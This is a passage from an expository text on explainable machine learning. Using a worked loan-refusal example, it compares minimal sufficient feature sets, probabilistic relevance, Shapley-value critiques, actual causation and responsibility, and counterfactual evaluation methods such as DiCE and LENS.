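The smallest sets have four features. There are nine of them, and all nine contain missed payments and high card balances.

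### Finding a set by deletion

Software usually looks for one minimal set instead of listing them all. Izza, Huang and colleagues (2022), in *On Computing Probabilistic Abductive Explanations*, set out the standard algorithm as a simple loop:

1. Start with all the features, which are always sufficient.
2. Pick a feature and check whether the others still in the set would guarantee the decision without it.
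3. If they would, delete the feature. If not, keep it.
4. Stop after trying every feature once.

The algorithm needs only one pass because adding features to a sufficient set never makes it insufficient. If the guarantee fails when a feature is removed, it will also fail if that feature is removed after further deletions.

The result depends on the order of deletion. Suppose the algorithm tries the loan features from smallest to largest. It deletes both 2-point features and all four 5-point features, then stops with the four largest features, which add up to 55 points. If it goes from largest to smallest instead, it deletes missed payments first, because the other nine features still add up to 59 points. It then has to keep high card balances and both 10-point features, deletes one 5-point feature and both 2-point features, and ends with six features worth exactly 50 points. Both results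 meet the definition, but the second is longer and leaves out the feature with the most points.

Izza and colleagues therefore order the features by estimated importance. For each feature, their program estimates how much less secure the decision becomes when that feature is free to vary, and it tries to delete the least important features first. They report that, in the probabilistic version of the problem described below, this often gets closer to a minimal set than a fixed order does. This is sensible, but it means that the estimated size of each feature's effect helps determine which sufficient set the user sees.

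For ten features, the loop makes ten checks, whereas testing every subset would take 1,024. Marques-Silva and Huang (2023), in *Explainability is NOT a Game*, test every subset for a small decision tree, but the tree has only four features and therefore 16 subsets. With more features, most of the computation goes into the individual checks. Each check searches for a counterexample, an input that matches the original on the features still in the set but receives a different decision. For the lender's table, a program only has to add up the points. For a more complicated model, the program translates the model into logical constraints and passes them to an automated solver.

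How hard it is to find an explanation depends on the type of model. Izza and colleagues list decision trees and naive Bayes classifiers (which treat features as independent within each class) among the models for which one can be found in polynomial time, meaning that the computation grows manageably with the size of the model. Random forests and boosted trees, which combine many decision trees, are hard in theory, but solvers can usually handle them in practice. Neural networks were still too hard in practice as of 2022. Xuanxiang Huang and Joao Marques-Silva made progress with them in *From Robustness to Explainability and Back Again* (2023) by requiring the guarantee to hold only for inputs within a chosen distance of the original. This weakens the guarantee, since an input further away may get a different decision.

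### Relevant features and competing sets

Sufficient sets also define relevance for single features. In *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability*, Huang and Marques-Silva (2023) call a feature relevant if it belongs to at least one minimal sufficient set, necessary if it belongs to all of them, and irrelevant if it belongs to none. Eight of the loan features are relevant by this definition. Loan purpose and application channel are irrelevant because, although they add to the score, they never change the decision. No feature is necessary, since even missed payments are absent from four of the 25 sets.

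Marques-Silva describes a duality between sets of features that guarantee a decision and sets whose change could reverse it. A feature belongs to some minimal set of the first kind exactly when it belongs to some minimal set of the second. An irrelevant feature is in no minimal set of either kind, so the lender could drop loan purpose and application channel from the explanation without hiding anything the applicant would ever need to change.

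Listing all eight relevant features makes a long explanation, but reporting one of the nine shortest sets leaves out four of them. The definition gives no reason to tell the applicant about her recent move instead of her lack of savings. Huang and Marques-Silva appeal to Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simpler of two otherwise equal explanations, to justify leaving out irrelevant features. The principle does not help choose between nine sets of the same size. A lender could report only the two features that all nine sets share, but these add up to 35 points and do not guarantee a refusal. It could prefer the set with 55 points because that set has the largest margin, but then the choice again depends on how many points the features have.

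Marques-Silva suggests that when explanation methods disagree, as Krishna and colleagues found, they may be returning different abductive explanations of the same decision. This could explain some disagreements, since two of the loan's minimal sets can share only two features, but it cannot explain disagreements in general, because a top-k list is not guaranteed to be sufficient.

The sufficient sets also depend on how the input is divided into features. If the lender records missed payments by quarter, as four features of 5 points each, the smallest sufficient sets have six features instead of four, and there are 56 of them. A smallest set then no longer has to include missed payments.

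The definition lets the features outside the set take any values, including combinations that never occur. Suppose that everyone with a short credit history also has a newly opened account. Missed payments, high card balances and short credit history are then enough to guarantee a refusal, because the new account always brings the total to 50. Considering only realistic inputs can therefore shorten an explanation without weakening the guarantee for real applicants, but this requires knowing which combinations are realistic.

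### Settling for a high probability

Abductive explanations can still be too long to use, but allowing a few exceptions can shorten them. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, who had developed LIME, did this in *Anchors* (2018). An anchor is a rule under which the model gives the same decision with high probability. For example, the words "not" and "bad" might anchor a classification of a film review as positive, because changing the other words rarely alters the result. The method builds rules one condition at a time and tests them on samples. It uses a bandit procedure like that of SHAP@k to concentrate the sampling on the most promising candidates. Among rules that appear precise enough, it gives priority to those that apply to more inputs.

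Anchors work with any model, because the method only needs to run it. Izza and colleagues instead analyse the model itself to find $\delta$-relevant sets, which meet this condition:

$$\Pr\bigl[\,\kappa(x) = c \ \big|\ x_i = v_i \ \text{ for every } i \in S\,\bigr] \ \ge\ \delta$$

The probability on the left is the precision of the set $S$. It is the chance that an input gets the decision $c$ if it shares the values in $S$ and is otherwise random. With $\delta = 1$ and every input possible, the condition is ordinary sufficiency. For the loan, suppose that each feature not held fixed is adverse with probability 1/2, independently of the others:

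| Features held fixed | Probability of refusal |
|---|---|
| None | 69/256 (0.27) |
| Missed payments | 1/2 |
| Missed payments, high card balances | 51/64 (0.80) |
| The same two and one 10-point feature | 31/32 (0.97) |
| The same three and any 5-point feature | 1 |

The fourth row has 31/32 because the three features add up to 45 points, so the lender approves the application only if the other 10-point feature and all four 5-point features are absent, which happens in one of 32 cases. The smallest set has four features at $\delta = 1$, three at 0.95, two at 0.75 and one at 0.5. The choice of $\delta$ therefore sets the length of the explanation, much as $k$ does in a top-k list, although $\delta$ has a meaning that a reader can interpret.

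The probabilities also depend on who the other applicants are. If each adverse feature had a probability of 1/10 instead of 1/2, the precision of the set that scored 0.97 would fall to 0.41. Izza and colleagues assume that features are independent and that all their values are equally likely. These assumptions make the calculation possible but rarely hold for real applicants.

How much this shortens explanations varies between models. In *Provably Precise, Succinct and Efficient Explanations for Decision Trees*, Izza, Ignatiev and colleagues (2022) trained a decision tree on spambase, a dataset for detecting junk e-mail. For 254 e-mails whose exact explanations had more than seven features, the average size fell from 10 features to 5 at a precision above 0.95, and to 3 at a precision of at least 0.90. Across all the e-mails sampled, the smallest sets shrank from an average of 7.4 features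 to 3.7 at the 0.95 threshold. On the letter dataset, the longer explanations shrank only from 8.9 features to 8.7.

The cutoff of seven features comes from the psychologist George Miller's 1956 estimate of how many items people can hold in mind. In their experiments with naive Bayes classifiers, Izza and colleagues also set target lengths of nine, seven and four features. At a threshold of 0.95, they reached the target of four for 80% of the cases from a census dataset but 46% of those from a chess dataset.

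Allowing exceptions also complicates the deletion algorithm, because fixing another feature can now lower the precision. If an applicant was refused despite having savings, holding her savings fixed makes refusal less likely. The algorithm may therefore stop at a set where it can't delete any single feature, even though it could delete two together. This rarely happened in the tests on decision trees, where at least 96% of the sets it found were fully minimal in every setting. Finding a set took about a hundredth of a second.

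In this comparison, anchors had an average precision below 0.95 on six of the seven datasets. On spambase, the anchor method had a target precision of 0.95 but averaged 0.65, with rules averaging 28 features. Izza and colleagues drew its samples from the same uniform distribution that they used to measure precision, so a mismatch between distributions does not explain the shortfall. The exact method has the advantage of using the tree's structure, which the anchor method cannot access and which is harder to use in larger models.

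Marques-Silva often criticises sampling-based methods because their explanations can be consistent with both an approved and a refused loan. This is also true of any $\delta$-relevant set with a precision below 1. But an applicant still learns a lot from a set that leads to refusal in 31 of 32 cases, and the exact version of the method lets the lender report how many exceptions there are.

### When Shapley values rank irrelevant features first

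Huang and Marques-Silva show that Shapley values do not always rank irrelevant features below relevant ones, so they can disagree with sufficient sets about what matters to a decision. Their simplest example has three features and can represent a second lender that approves anyone with an income and either savings or a guarantor. An applicant has a guarantor but no income or savings. The lack of income is enough for a refusal, so the other two features are irrelevant. But when absent features take random values, the Shapley values for approval are −0.417 for income, −0.042 for savings and 0.083 for the guarantor. The guarantor gets a positive value because having one makes approval more likely on average, even though it could not help this applicant.

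Income still ranks first in that case. For any number of features from four upwards, Huang and Marques-Silva can construct a model in which an irrelevant feature has the largest Shapley value of all:

1. Take a function that outputs 0 for the input to explain, 1 for every input that differs from it in exactly one feature, and 0 for all others.
2. Add one more feature as a switch. When the switch is on, the model outputs the function's value. When it is off, the model outputs 0.
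3. Explain the original input with the switch on. The output is 0.

To guarantee an output of 0, one has to fix all the original features, since freeing any of them allows an output of 1. The switch never helps, because turning it off could only produce another 0. It is therefore irrelevant. But while some of the original features are still free, fixing the switch in the "on" position doubles the average output. With three original features, the averages are:

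| Original features already fixed | Average output, switch free | Average output, switch on | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3/16 | 3/8 | 3/16 |
| 1 | 1/4 | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| 2 | 1/4 | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In a random order, the switch is equally likely to come after zero, one, two or three of the other features, so its Shapley value is the average of the last column, 11/64 or about 0.17. Each of the three relevant features gets about −0.12, so ranking features by absolute value would put the irrelevant switch first.

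Huang and Marques-Silva had previously found such cases by searching through functions with up to four features. The construction shows that they also exist for larger numbers of features, but not that they are common. Of the more than four billion possible functions of five yes-or-no features, at least 15 provably have an irrelevant feature ranked above a relevant one. Huang and Marques-Silva describe their minimums as loose, so the true numbers may be much higher. The practical importance of these cases depends on how often they occur in the models that people train.

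The refused applicant's explanation does not have this problem, because all ten of her features are adverse and an adverse feature never lowers a score. In such a model, a feature that belongs to none of her minimal sufficient sets cannot affect anyone's decision, so its Shapley value for the refusal is zero.

A defender of Shapley values can reply that the two criteria measure different things. The value of 0.17 correctly describes how much the switch raises the average output as features are fixed in a random order, while logical relevance concerns what guarantees the decision for this particular input. The Shapley value is zero for features the model never uses, but the model does use the switch. Huang and Marques-Silva anticipate this reply. They point out that people commonly take Shapley values to measure a feature's influence on the prediction, and quote an early paper on the method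 which states that any feature with no influence is assigned a contribution of zero.

The reply succeeds as a defence of the mathematics, so "refutation" is too strong a word. However, it concedes that a high Shapley value does not show that a feature helped to secure the decision. This matters to an applicant who asks why she was refused, because someone who examines the top-ranked features first may start with the wrong one. Researchers have been divided about the argument. Huang and Marques-Silva report that the NeurIPS machine-learning conference rejected their paper in 2023, while *Communications of the ACM* accepted an extensively revised version of *Explainability is NOT a Game*.

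### Scores based on sufficient sets

The same researchers later concluded that Shapley's formula was not at fault. In *On Correcting SHAP Scores* (2024), Olivier Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva blame the function $v$ that people put into it, which usually gives the average output when a group of features is present. One of their replacements asks only whether the group is sufficient:

$$v(S) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if fixing the features in } S \text{ guarantees the decision} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

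An irrelevant feature gets zero under this definition. If a group containing the feature is sufficient, it contains a minimal sufficient set. That set cannot include the irrelevant feature, so the group is still sufficient without it. In the switch example, the three relevant features now get 1/3 each and the switch gets zero.

For the loan, the corrected scores equal the attributions to the refusal under the all-zero baseline. They run from about 0.30 for missed payments to 0.06 for each 5-point feature and zero for the two 2-point features. Setting absent features to zero gives each one the value most favorable to the applicant, so a group that reaches 50 points on this baseline reaches it whatever values the other features take. Choosing the explanandum and baseline carefully can therefore have the same effect as the correction, at least when a model's features all push in one direction.

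In the July lecture *Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution*, Marques-Silva (2026) presented this line of work as a move from SHAP to a corrected version called nuSHAP. Evaluating a group with the function above requires a sufficiency check, so these scores are hardest to compute for models where those checks are slow.

In *On Formal Feature Attribution and Its Approximation* (2023), Jinqiang Yu, Alexey Ignatiev and Peter Stuckey proposed a simpler score, the proportion of minimal sufficient sets that contain a feature. Missed payments belong to 21 of the loan's 25 sets, so they score 84%. High card balances score 68%, the 10-point features 64% each and the 5-point features 52% each. The ranking is the same as before, but the gaps are much smaller. If only the nine smallest sets were counted, the top two features would score 100% each, the 10-point features 56% each and the 5-point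 features 22% each.

Both scores exclude irrelevant features from the explanation, but eight relevant ones remain. Shortening the list further would again require a cutoff.

### Strevens's kairetic account

In *Depth* (2008), the philosopher Michael Strevens developed a very similar test for which causes belong in a scientific explanation. Almost everything in an event's past had some physical influence on it. For example, Mars exerted a gravitational pull on Rasputin as he was dying, but nobody would mention this in explaining his death. Strevens wanted an objective criterion for excluding such influences that didn't depend on what an audience finds interesting. He called his account kairetic, from a Greek word for a crucial moment.

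The test starts with a detailed and accurate causal model, a set of facts and laws that together entail the event. The first step removes everything the model doesn't need to entail the event. For example, it removes the pull of Mars from a model of Rasputin's death, because the rest of the model still entails that he died. The second step makes what remains as abstract as possible without losing the entailment, and whatever is left made the difference to the event. If a ten-kilogram cannonball broke a window, its exact mass made no difference, since a slightly lighter ball would also have broken it, but the fact that it was heavy enough did.

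The removal step is essentially the deletion algorithm, and the models it produces correspond to prime implicants. Strevens's abstraction step goes further than the standard definition of an abductive explanation, which fixes each feature at its exact value. For example, an abductive explanation of a lender's decision might cite an income of exactly $40,000 when any income below $45,000 would have led to the same result. Marques-Silva notes that the definition can be extended to ranges of values, as some work on decision trees has done, and this brings the two accounts closer together.

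Strevens also requires the model to entail the event by following the process that caused it. This requirement matters when the search for sufficient sets is limited to realistic inputs. In the earlier example, applicants ticked a box for a new telephone number exactly when they had recently moved. Among realistic applicants, missed payments, high card balances, short employment and a ticked box guarantee a refusal. The set is minimal, so the box would count as relevant. Strevens can exclude the box because the lender's model never uses it, and the set entails a refusal only because a ticked box implies a recent move.

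Neither account provides a way to choose among the nine smallest sets. For Strevens, a factor makes a difference if it remains in at least one of the reduced models, which parallels the definition of a relevant feature. Applying only his removal step to the loan gives the same eight features. This is a reasonable answer to which factors made a difference, but it does not determine which four the lender should put in a letter.

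The abstraction step reduces the nine competing sets to a single factor, but that factor is uninformative. All 25 minimal sets add up to at least 50 points, and "the applicant had at least 50 points" is more abstract than any list of features and entails the refusal by itself. The applicant could have worked this out from the refusal and the lender's threshold. Any classifier that compares a score with a threshold has an equally uninformative explanation of each decision.

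Strevens needs to limit abstraction for a different reason. Without a limit, one could replace the true cause of a death with "he was either drowned or poisoned", which is more abstract and still entails the death. Strevens therefore requires a model to be cohesive, meaning that the ways of making it true must form a connected range of causally similar cases. Drowning and poisoning kill in different ways, so the disjunction is not cohesive.

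Whether "at least 50 points" is cohesive depends on which causal process we consider. Inside the lender's program, every combination works the same way, because the program adds up the points and compares the total with 50. On this view, the abstract factor is cohesive and is the best explanation of the refusal. If the process also includes how the applicant came to have those points, the combinations are very different, since missing payments and changing jobs have little in common. The abstract factor then resembles the disjunction of drowning and poisoning, and the separate sets remain.

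Even on the first view, the applicant can ask why she had at least 50 points. The minimal sets of features that guarantee this are the same 25 as before.

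## Relevance as counterfactual dependence

A refused applicant often wants to know what would have got her approved. A but-for factor is a feature whose change alone would have changed the decision. Hume described this kind of dependence in 1748, when he wrote that without the cause the effect "never had existed", and the philosopher David Lewis built a theory of causation on it in 1973.

The applicant with 79 points has no but-for factors. Her missed payments carry the largest penalty, but without them she would still score 59 and the lender would still refuse her. The same result follows from her 25 minimal sufficient sets, because no feature belongs to all of them. A but-for factor must belong to every minimal sufficient set, since a set without it would guarantee the refusal even if that factor changed.

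The refusal is overdetermined. She has more than enough penalties for it, so no single one is decisive. An applicant with only the four largest penalties would score 55, and each of the four would be a but-for factor. Our applicant has the same four and six more, but none of her ten penalties is a but-for factor. The criterion needs to be revised because it gives an empty explanation for the weaker application.

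### The smallest reversing changes

One repair is to let several features change together. The applicant has to lose at least 30 points, and three pairs of features are enough:

| Features removed | Remaining score |
|---|---|
| Missed payments, high card balances | 44 |
| Missed payments, short employment | 49 |
| Missed payments, short credit history | 49 |

Every other pair leaves at least 54 points. In total, 30 sets of features can reverse the refusal without any superfluous member: the three pairs, 15 sets of three, 10 of four and two of five. None of these sets includes loan purpose or application channel.

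Missed payments are in all three pairs, but the applicant can't undo them. If she leaves them aside, she needs at least three changes. She could pay down her cards, stay in her job and open a savings account, which would remove exactly 30 points. What counts as the smallest change therefore depends on how one measures size. A widely used method, which Sandra Wachter and two colleagues proposed in 2017, searches for a changed input $c$ that minimises

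$$\text{loss}\bigl(f(c),\, y\bigr) + \lambda \cdot \text{dist}(c, x)$$

The first term is small when the model gives $c$ the desired output $y$, and the second is small when $c$ is close to the original input $x$. Someone has to define the distance, for instance by deciding whether another year in the same job is a bigger change than $1,000 less card debt. A later program, DiCE (Diverse Counterfactual Explanations), returns several changed inputs at once and rewards differences between them.

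### Actual causes

Halpern and Pearl, in *Causes and Explanations*, keep to single factors and relax the test instead. In one example, two arsonists drop lit matches in a dry forest. Either match alone would have burned down the whole forest, so neither is a but-for cause, yet it would be odd to say that neither arsonist caused the fire. If the second arsonist had not dropped his match, the fire would have depended on the first match. Halpern and Pearl count a factor as an actual cause if the outcome depends on it under some such altered circumstances, which they call a contingency.

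For a classifier $\kappa$ whose features do not affect one another, feature $i$ is an actual cause of the decision $c$ if some set of other features can take new values $w'$ such that

$$\kappa(v_i,\, w',\, r) = c \quad\text{and}\quad \kappa(v_i',\, w',\, r) \neq c$$

Here $v_i$ is the feature's actual value, $v_i'$ is an alternative, and $r$ denotes the actual values of the remaining features. The first condition requires the decision to stay the same after the preliminary changes, and Halpern and Pearl also require it to stay the same under every subset of those changes. If no preliminary changes are needed, the feature is a but-for factor.

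Short employment passes this test. Without missed payments, the applicant scores 59 and the lender still refuses her. Without short employment as well, she scores 49 and gets the loan. All eight features worth at least 5 points pass in a similar way. Loan purpose and application channel fail because removing them never changes the decision.

These are the eight features that belong to at least one minimal sufficient set. The legal scholar Richard Wright proposed a similar test, called NESS, under which a cause is a necessary element of a sufficient set. *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* (Halpern, 2014) compares this test with the structural definition. Actual causation thus solves the problem of the empty explanation, but it gives the applicant a list of eight features.

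### Degrees of responsibility

Chockler and Halpern, in *Responsibility and Blame*, rank actual causes by how much else has to change before they become decisive:

$$\text{degree of responsibility} = \frac{1}{k+1}$$

Here $k$ is the smallest number of other changes needed to make the outcome depend on the factor. If a candidate wins an election 6–5, each of the winner's six voters is decisive and has a responsibility of 1. If the candidate wins 11–0, five other voters would have to switch sides before any one vote mattered, so each voter's responsibility is 1/6. A factor that is not an actual cause has a responsibility of 0.

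| Feature | Removed first | $k$ | Responsibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missed payments | High card balances | 1 | 1/2 |
| High card balances, short employment or short credit history | Missed payments | 1 | 1/2 |
| Any 5-point feature | Missed payments and another 5-point feature | 2 | 1/3 |
| Loan purpose or application channel | Nothing works | – | 0 |

For the loan, a feature's responsibility is one divided by the size of the smallest reversing set that contains it. Keeping only the features with the highest responsibility gives the same four as the 10% rule, but this cutoff has a clear meaning, because each of the four becomes decisive after one other feature is changed.

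However, the measure is coarse. Missed payments belong to all three reversing pairs and short employment to only one, yet both get a responsibility of 1/2. Like the earlier criteria, the measure depends on the choice of features. If the lender records missed payments by quarter, no pair of changes reverses the refusal. The smallest reversing sets have three members, and all 11 relevant features get 1/3, so the criterion no longer separates high card balances from a recent move.

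Some evidence suggests that people judge responsibility in roughly this way. Tim Miller's review *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017) describes experiments by Gerstenberg and Lagnado in which teams of people counted triangles. Chockler and Halpern's measure predicted how participants assigned responsibility better than either a simple but-for model or a model based on how far each player's count was from the correct number. The experiments concerned members of a team, though, and people may judge the entries on a loan application differently.

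### A true explanation that hides a second ground

McDonnell (2023), in *The Philosophy of X in XAI*, describes a system that rejects a loan candidate and gives a short employment contract as the reason. The reason is genuine, but the system learned from biased data and would have rejected the candidate anyway because of their ethnicity. The explanation falsely implies that a longer contract would lead to approval, and it hides the discrimination.

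A search for sufficient sets can make this mistake. A short contract alone is enough for a rejection, so a program that looks for one minimal sufficient set may return only the contract. The smallest change that reverses the decision is harder to misuse, because it has to include both the contract and the ethnicity. McDonnell recommends making the contrast explicit by asking why the system rejected the candidate rather than accepting them. Citing the contract alone doesn't explain this, since a longer one would not have led to acceptance. McDonnell also recommends stating which interventions would produce the other outcome, and whether someone has to remove one barrier or several.

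Whether actual causation exposes the discrimination depends on the model of the system. If the model contains only the inputs and the decision, the contract and the ethnicity are like the two matches, and each is an actual cause with a responsibility of 1/2. But if the program checks the contract first and stops as soon as an application fails, the ethnicity check never runs.

Philosophers know this structure from the story of Suzy and Billy, who both throw rocks at a bottle. Suzy's rock shatters it, but Billy's would have done so a moment later, so neither throw is a but-for cause. Halpern and Pearl's definition counts Suzy's throw as a cause but not Billy's, as long as the model has separate variables for whose rock hits the bottle. By the same reasoning, the contract would be the only actual cause of the rejection, and the explanation would omit ethnicity because a programmer put the contract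 check first.

Halpern and Pearl accept that causal claims hold only relative to a model, and they consider this an advantage because it moves the argument to which model is better. For someone looking for discrimination, the simpler model is better here because the order of the checks doesn't affect who gets a loan.

The points table produces a milder form of masking. Suppose the lender's letter lists the four largest penalties. They add up to 55 points, which guarantees a refusal, and the applicant could infer from this total that fixing any one of them would avoid it. But the six unlisted penalties add another 24 points. If she fixed only her short employment, she would score 69 and still be refused.

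### Testing the top-ranked features in 2021

If users treat the top features in a LIME or SHAP ranking as the reasons for a decision, it matters whether changing those features would change the decision. Mothilal, Tan and colleagues (2021) tested this in *Towards Unifying Feature Attribution and Counterfactual Explanations*.

They first show how far the two ideas can diverge, using a model with two inputs between 0 and 1. The model outputs 1 when $0.45x_1 + 0.1x_2 \ge 0.5$. In the example, both inputs are 1, so the output is 1. Lowering either input enough changes the output, so both are but-for factors.

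| Method | Score for $x_1$ | Score for $x_2$ |
|---|---|---|
| LIME | 0.34 | 0.07 |
| SHAP, median baseline | 1.0 | 0.0 |
| SHAP, training-data baseline | 0.69 | 0.28 |
| Share of DiCE's counterfactuals that change it | 0.975 | 0.967 |
| Share of Wachter counterfactuals that change it | 1.0 | 0.975 |

A counterfactual here is a changed input that produces the other output. With a median baseline, SHAP assigns $x_2$ zero attribution because raising $x_1$ from 0.5 to 1 is enough to reach the threshold. Yet reducing $x_2$ from 1 to 0.49 would reverse the output.

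For the main tests, Mothilal and colleagues trained models on three datasets: Adult-Income and LendingClub, with eight features each, and German Credit, with 20. They took 200 random cases from each and ranked the features with LIME and SHAP. Then they asked the two counterfactual methods for up to eight changed inputs per case, allowing only one of the top three features to change. The score for a feature is

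$$\text{necessity} = \frac{\text{distinct counterfactuals found by changing this feature only}}{\text{counterfactuals requested}}$$

On German Credit, changing a top-three feature produced a counterfactual less than 50% of the time, and for many of these features less than 30%. Changing the features outside the top three almost always produced one. The pattern was similar but weaker on Adult-Income. LendingClub was different because one feature, the company's own loan grade, dominated the model. LIME ranked the grade first in 98% of cases and SHAP in 73%. When the researchers requested a single counterfactual, changing LIME's top feature nearly always produced one.

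To test sufficiency, they reversed the procedure by holding a top feature fixed and letting all the others change. If that feature was enough to guarantee the decision, counterfactuals should have become hard to find. On Adult-Income and German Credit, counterfactuals were as easy to find as before, so the sufficiency scores were close to zero. With DiCE, even the loan grade scored below 20%.

These figures make LIME and SHAP look worse than they are. The German Credit comparison sets one feature against 17, and the loan example would give the same result even if the attributions were perfectly accurate. None of the applicant's top three features can reverse the refusal on its own, but the other seven, which carry 34 points in total, can do so together. The necessity score also falls for arithmetical reasons when the researchers request more counterfactuals. The loan grade has seven levels,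 so changing it can yield at most six distinct counterfactuals, and its score cannot exceed 75% when eight are requested. The ranks did carry some information, since necessity generally fell from the first feature to the third. The one exception was LIME's second feature on Adult-Income.

The test on hospital data is more troubling because it compares individual features. Mothilal and colleagues reproduced a neural network that uses 222 features to predict whether an emergency patient will be admitted. Changing LIME's third-ranked feature produced almost twice as many counterfactuals as changing its first or second. In about 26% of cases, the third-ranked feature was the severity level assigned by the triage nurse, which LIME had ranked below less decisive features.

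The choice of method also affected whether the hospital model looked fair. LIME gave more weight to patients' complaints than to demographic features such as race, gender and religion. SHAP and the counterfactual scores indicated that demographic features could change predictions too. Using these features may be medically legitimate, as Mothilal and colleagues point out, but an auditor who used only LIME might not have thought to check whether it was.

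### LENS

Watson and colleagues evaluate sets of features instead of single ones. Their method, LENS (Local Explanations via Necessity and Sufficiency), uses two probabilities. A factor $c$ is a condition such as "has missed payments", and $z$ is a case drawn from a population that the user specifies:

$$PS(c, y) = \Pr\bigl[f(z) = y \mid c(z) = 1\bigr], \qquad PN(c, y) = \Pr\bigl[c(z) = 1 \mid f(z) = y\bigr]$$

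The probability of sufficiency, $PS$, is the same precision used to define $\delta$-relevant sets, but it can be calculated for any condition. The probability of necessity, $PN$, is the fraction of cases with the decision that also have the factor. Watson and colleagues compare $PN$ to the recall of a rule that predicts the decision from the factor.

Suppose again that a coin flip decides whether each of the applicant's ten penalties is present. Missed payments then have a $PS$ of 1/2 and a $PN$ of 64/69, or 0.93, because nearly all the refused combinations include them. This $PN$ differs from Judea Pearl's probability of necessity, which is a but-for test. Pearl's measure is the probability that the outcome would have been different without the factor, and for this applicant it is zero for every feature. The two measures can differ even for a feature that has no influence on any decision,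 such as the application channel, which has a $PN$ of 0.5 because half of the refused combinations include it.

LENS avoids this problem by using necessity only to evaluate factors that have already passed a test of sufficiency:

1. The user supplies an ordering of the factors, for example one that prefers fewer features or cheaper changes.
2. LENS goes through the factors from the most preferred, skipping any for which it has already accepted a preferable alternative.
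3. It estimates each factor's $PS$ from samples and accepts the factor if the result reaches a threshold $\tau$.
4. It reports the share of cases with the decision that the accepted factors cover between them.

With $\tau = 1$ and a preference for smaller subsets, LENS would return all 25 of the applicant's minimal sufficient sets, which cover every refusal. The nine sets with four features cover two thirds of the refused combinations, and the set with the four largest penalties covers only 23%. These figures show a lender how many of the refused combinations a shorter letter would leave out. Watson and colleagues let the user choose the preference ordering over subsets, however idiosyncratic.

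LENS and SHAP were compared on 50 inputs from German Credit and 25 from a collection of spam and ordinary e-mails. At every size from one to nine features, the best sets that LENS found had a higher $PS$ than the sets of SHAP's top features. This is close to guaranteed, since LENS searches for sets with a high $PS$ and SHAP does not. The comparison does show that a user who needs a sufficient set should search for one directly instead of taking the top features from a ranking.

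The but-for test works well in an example with film reviews. A model wrongly classified the text "read book forget movie" as positive. LENS found that replacing any one of "read", "forget" and "movie" with a neutral word reversed the classification. Together, the three words were sufficient for the positive classification.

LENS can also search for changes that reverse a decision. It found lower-cost changes than DiCE for the vast majority of 50 cases from the Adult data. LENS reports which features to change, such as age and occupation, and the lowest-cost change to them that reverses the decision. DiCE may instead give several answers that involve the same features, such as being 91 and retired, or 44 and a teacher.

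### What later tests add

Bilodeau and colleagues, and Huang and Marques-Silva, have since proved limits on attributions that make the 2021 mismatches less surprising. A later experiment shows that the mismatch also varies with the model.

Chowdhury, Mustafa and colleagues (2025), in *A unified framework for evaluating robustness of Machine Learning Interpretability*, studied models that predict whether a drilling site contains oil or gas, a task geologists call prospect risking. The data have 35 attributes, many of them expert ratings of seismic signals. The four classifiers were logistic regression, naive Bayes, a random forest and a weighted vote of the three. They classified between 73% and 75% of the 101 test cases correctly.

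DiCE becomes slow and unreliable when there are many features, so Chowdhury and colleagues changed feature values directly. A feature's necessity score is the share of changes to it that alter the prediction. For sufficiency, they took the feature's value from one case, inserted it into cases with the opposite prediction, and counted how many of those predictions switched. They then checked whether features that LIME and SHAP ranked higher also had higher scores.

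Under both LIME and SHAP, the second-ranked features were more necessary than the first-ranked ones for naive Bayes and for the weighted vote. These results are weaker evidence than two independent failures would be, because naive Bayes had five of the seven votes. The rankings matched necessity better for the random forest under both methods, and for logistic regression under SHAP. The scores for each rank are also averages over the whole dataset, so they can't show whether the top-ranked feature made a difference in the particular case being explained.

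SHAP's rankings did well on sufficiency for all four models. The near-zero scores of 2021 came from a different test, in which Mothilal and colleagues asked whether a feature could keep a decision in place while everything else changed. Almost no single feature can. Chowdhury and colleagues asked whether adding a feature's value could change the decision. Missed payments fail the first test because their 20 points don't guarantee a decision, but they pass the second for any applicant who has between 30 and 49 points without them. SHAP averages the effects of adding a feature to different groups of features, so it can be expected to do well on the second test.

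### Impossible inputs

All these tests change some features while holding others fixed, which can produce combinations of feature values that no real case could have. Suppose, as before, that everyone with a short credit history also has a newly opened account. Testing the new account alone requires an applicant with a short credit history and no new account. A neural network trained on real applications will have had no such applicant in its training data, so its output may reflect little more than chance in how it was trained. Mothilal and colleagues assume that any feature can change without affecting the others, as do Chowdhury and colleagues. Watson and colleagues rightly call this a strong assumption.

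One reply is that the tests concern the model, which has an output for every input, however strange. This is a complete answer for the lender's points table, because the table adds points the same way for possible and impossible applicants. It also works for an engineer looking for bugs. It is less convincing when a user wants to understand a learned model's decisions about real people.

Another reply is to rule out unreasonable contingencies. Halpern and Pearl's framework permits a list of allowable settings, and Halpern's later review refines the definition to account for what is normal or typical. In the loan example, the new account keeps its responsibility of 1/3 under this restriction, because the hypothetical applicants involved are all possible. Removing high card balances and short credit history leaves 54 points, and then removing the new account leaves 49.

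The restriction can also improve the result. Chockler and Halpern show that Suzy's responsibility for the broken bottle is 1 if the test may hold fixed that Billy's rock did not hit. But Billy's aim is perfect, so his rock could not have missed if Suzy had not thrown hers. If the test excludes this contingency, her responsibility is 1/2. The same calculation applies to the program that checks the contract before the ethnicity. The contract is still the only actual cause, but its responsibility falls from 1 to 1/2, which shows that something else would also have to change for the outcome to differ.

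Another option, from Watson and colleagues, is to let a change in one feature carry through to the features it affects. They illustrate it with a 23-year-old man from the German Credit data whose application the model rejected. When they treated features as independent, the suggested changes included a highly skilled job, a shorter loan, or being 34 with a different savings status. When they used an assumed diagram of how the features affect each other, the list included being 24, a very small change, because age also influenced other features. They set the threshold for success to zero, so none of these changes had to be reliable.

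This approach needs a causal model of the applicant's life as well as the lender's model, and it can substantially change the explanation. Suppose our applicant changed jobs only because she moved. Without the move, she would avoid both penalties. Reversing the refusal would then take only one change besides the move, so the move's responsibility would rise from 1/3 to 1/2. This result is useful if she wants to know what in her life led to the refusal, but misleading if she wants to know what the lender penalised most heavily, because the lender's penalty for a recent move is still only 5 points.

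An input can be possible even if nobody could make the change that would produce it. The candidate in McDonnell's example cannot change ethnicity, but an otherwise similar candidate of another ethnicity could exist. Software that searches only for changes a person could make would never test ethnicity, so it would find no way to get the candidate accepted and would not reveal why.

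## Relevance as a statistically detectable effect

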